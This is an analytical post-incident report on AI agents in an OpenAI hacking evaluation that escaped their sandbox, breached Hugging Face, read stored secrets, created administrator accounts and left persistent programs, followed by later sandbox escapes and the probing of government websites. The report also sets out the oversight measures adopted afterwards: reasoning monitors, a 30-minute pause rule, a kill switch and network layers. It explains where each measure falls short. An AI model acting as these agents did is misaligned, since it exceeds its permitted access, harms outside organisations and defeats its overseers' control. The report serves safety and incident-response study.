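At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the mirror's cloud identities. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that same tool. They also took over a machine running one of the mirror's containers and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The incident had begun with outbound traffic, but at some point that day the agents also created load balancers that could have opened part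 of OpenAI's internal systems to inbound traffic from the internet.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which led them to connect the two incidents. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment and initially denied all outbound traffic. They blocked access to the mirror and later removed it from that environment. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

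Stopping the model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using that family of models, but then found one more copy and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of where its models were running.

The table gives the main delays. Times are in UTC, and rows without a time count calendar days.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach outside addresses through the mirror, 26 May | Staff take the mirror offline, 5 July | 40 days |
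| On-call staff advise against stopping the run, 27 June | Staff take the mirror offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt mirror comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | Agents obtain the first Hugging Face production secrets, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4 hours 32 minutes |
| Agents obtain those secrets, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours 25 minutes |
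| The tool raises the alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Agents create an administrator account, 19 July, 16:48 | Staff delete the account, 20 July, 00:55 | 8 hours 7 minutes |

The first two delays were mostly failures to act, because an OpenAI team had noticed the problem in late May and the on-call staff had diagnosed it in June. The eight-day delay from 11 to 19 July was a failure of detection. The delay of five and a half hours on 19 July is easier to excuse, because an alert about cloud identities doesn't immediately point to a particular test. That response would be quick by ordinary standards, but it was too slow here because agents had read the stored secrets within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert.

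### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI lists its security, monitoring and incident-response measures under the heading "Changes made", but some were still in development when it published the list. This was the position on 26 August:

| Change | Already in place | Still planned or under way |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required for high-risk or untrusted code | |
| Two independent network layers | Protecting high-risk workloads, with one layer at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Tighter limits on outbound traffic across research clusters |
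| Removal of the mirror | Complete in the affected environment | Isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
| Reasoning monitors | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Covering all work in which a model has tools |
| 30-minute rule | In force for the most severe alerts | Ending a test automatically if nobody answers the alert |
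| Halting a class of runs | Responders could end the experiment that triggered an alert | A tool to halt tests by workload, agent or task across the company |

The second network layer is a separate firewall at the cluster, which should still block agents' traffic if they take over the sandbox's network controls or a server the sandbox is allowed to contact. OpenAI acknowledges that this only works if the two layers don't depend on the same software or credentials.

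A reasoning monitor is an automated system that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes another check, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

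OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, under the 30-minute rule, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders knew the alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. On 19 July a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read the secrets, but someone would still have had to work out which runs to pause.

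The changes delayed training and required more computing. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training, for models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the computing overhead during development at 20%.

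### Later reports

The August changes did not solve the problem. In a late September newsletter, *Did OpenAI lose control?*, Ruiz reports that OpenAI paused training a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. The day the newsletter came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

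By October OpenAI had moved the training and testing of its most capable models to offline environments, and had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These results mean that a microVM and strict network controls don't guarantee containment, even after an expensive redesign.

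The tool for halting runs existed by November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that is connected to every research workload in which a model produces output and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, describes the 35 seconds as a target. Control Room is designed to fail closed, so the models stop if it goes down.

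Control Room would have shortened the last step on 19 July from minutes or hours to seconds, but it would not have made anyone decide to stop the run on 27 June. Stopping a model's output also doesn't remove programs it has installed elsewhere. In July, a program that agents had installed on Hugging Face's workers checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped the models, the new commands would have stopped, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program and replace its credentials.

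At OpenAI, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report summarising OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, which was still a goal in August.

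### Whether the new monitors would have caught it

OpenAI had reasoning monitors before the incident, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in August would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. OpenAI also improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this incident. If those improvements were part of the system it tested, the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect a different kind of attack.

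A day's warning would also have been less than OpenAI had. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and staff had noticed the internet access a month before the alert. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, so the 30-minute rule seems at least as important as the monitors.

The page might also have come too late for others. The first Hugging Face secrets leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page one day earlier would have arrived early on 10 July. By then agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken over the application at Modal. OpenAI gives no exact time, only "more than a day", so the page could have come sooner.

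OpenAI also tested the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its commercial products. With these, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This measure takes little effort, but it might also lower the maximum ability that the test is meant to measure, so an evaluator would have to check whether the scores changed too.

### Unknown flaws or an unsound design

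OpenAI's early statements supported a fairly forgiving reading of the incident, in which the models got past a sound design by finding unknown flaws. There is good evidence for part of this. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, the firewall blocked direct attempts to connect, and OpenAI had tested the environment. The agents found several unknown flaws in Artifactory and more in Hugging Face's software, and an operator cannot install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported.

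The sequence of events better supports the other reading, that shared services and slow escalation made the design unsound. The May message board required no flaw. The internet route did, but within two days of OpenAI fixing the flaws it knew about, agents found another. A design that fails whenever one complicated server has an unknown flaw is weak, because complicated servers usually have some. On 19 July agents also broke out of a container using an already public flaw in the Linux kernel, so OpenAI could have fixed at least one of the weaknesses.

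The escalation failures don't depend on software flaws either. One team knew about the messages and internet access in late May, and the on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. The leaders who treated the 5 July incident as a break-in on one server knew about neither. With that information, they might have removed the mirror instead of rebuilding it. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) also treats the dates as the most revealing part of OpenAI's account.

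OpenAI has moved towards this second reading. It concedes in its technical report that blocking direct internet access is not enough when sandboxes can reach and exploit shared services. The report also says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day says they "should have". OpenAI's remedies also fit this reading, since it removed the mirror from the affected environment instead of only repairing it again.

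It is still unclear why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test, or they may have lacked the authority to stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report leaves out the employees' reasoning. This criticism is fair because the right remedy depends on that reasoning. A clearer rule would help if staff misjudged the danger, but if they feared delaying an important test, they would need support from their managers.

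Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary when it isn't. OpenAI has since put more weight on the models' behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Both explanations can be true, because better-behaved models would have made the attack less likely, but a sandbox for testing hacking ability has to contain the model even when it behaves badly.

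Hawk's strict level avoids some of these weaknesses. Each sample has its own egress proxy, which normally blocks uploads and private addresses, so a sandbox could not use it to reach an internal package server like OpenAI's. This is a comparison of designs, and Hawk's proxy could also contain unknown flaws. An operator who gave Hawk sandboxes a separate route to a shared package server would bring back much of the risk.

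### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek, which concludes that the risk is systemic across the industry. In each of the three companies' cases, a test affected someone outside it, but this doesn't establish that the designs had the same weakness.

A model can reach a real organisation through a shared service, as at OpenAI, or through internet access that evaluators granted deliberately, as in AISI's July tests. Removing a package mirror would help in the first case but not in the second, where evaluators would need to limit or supervise the model's internet access. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta are therefore good evidence that evaluations at more than one company can harm outsiders, but they do little to show that indirect network paths are the usual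 cause.
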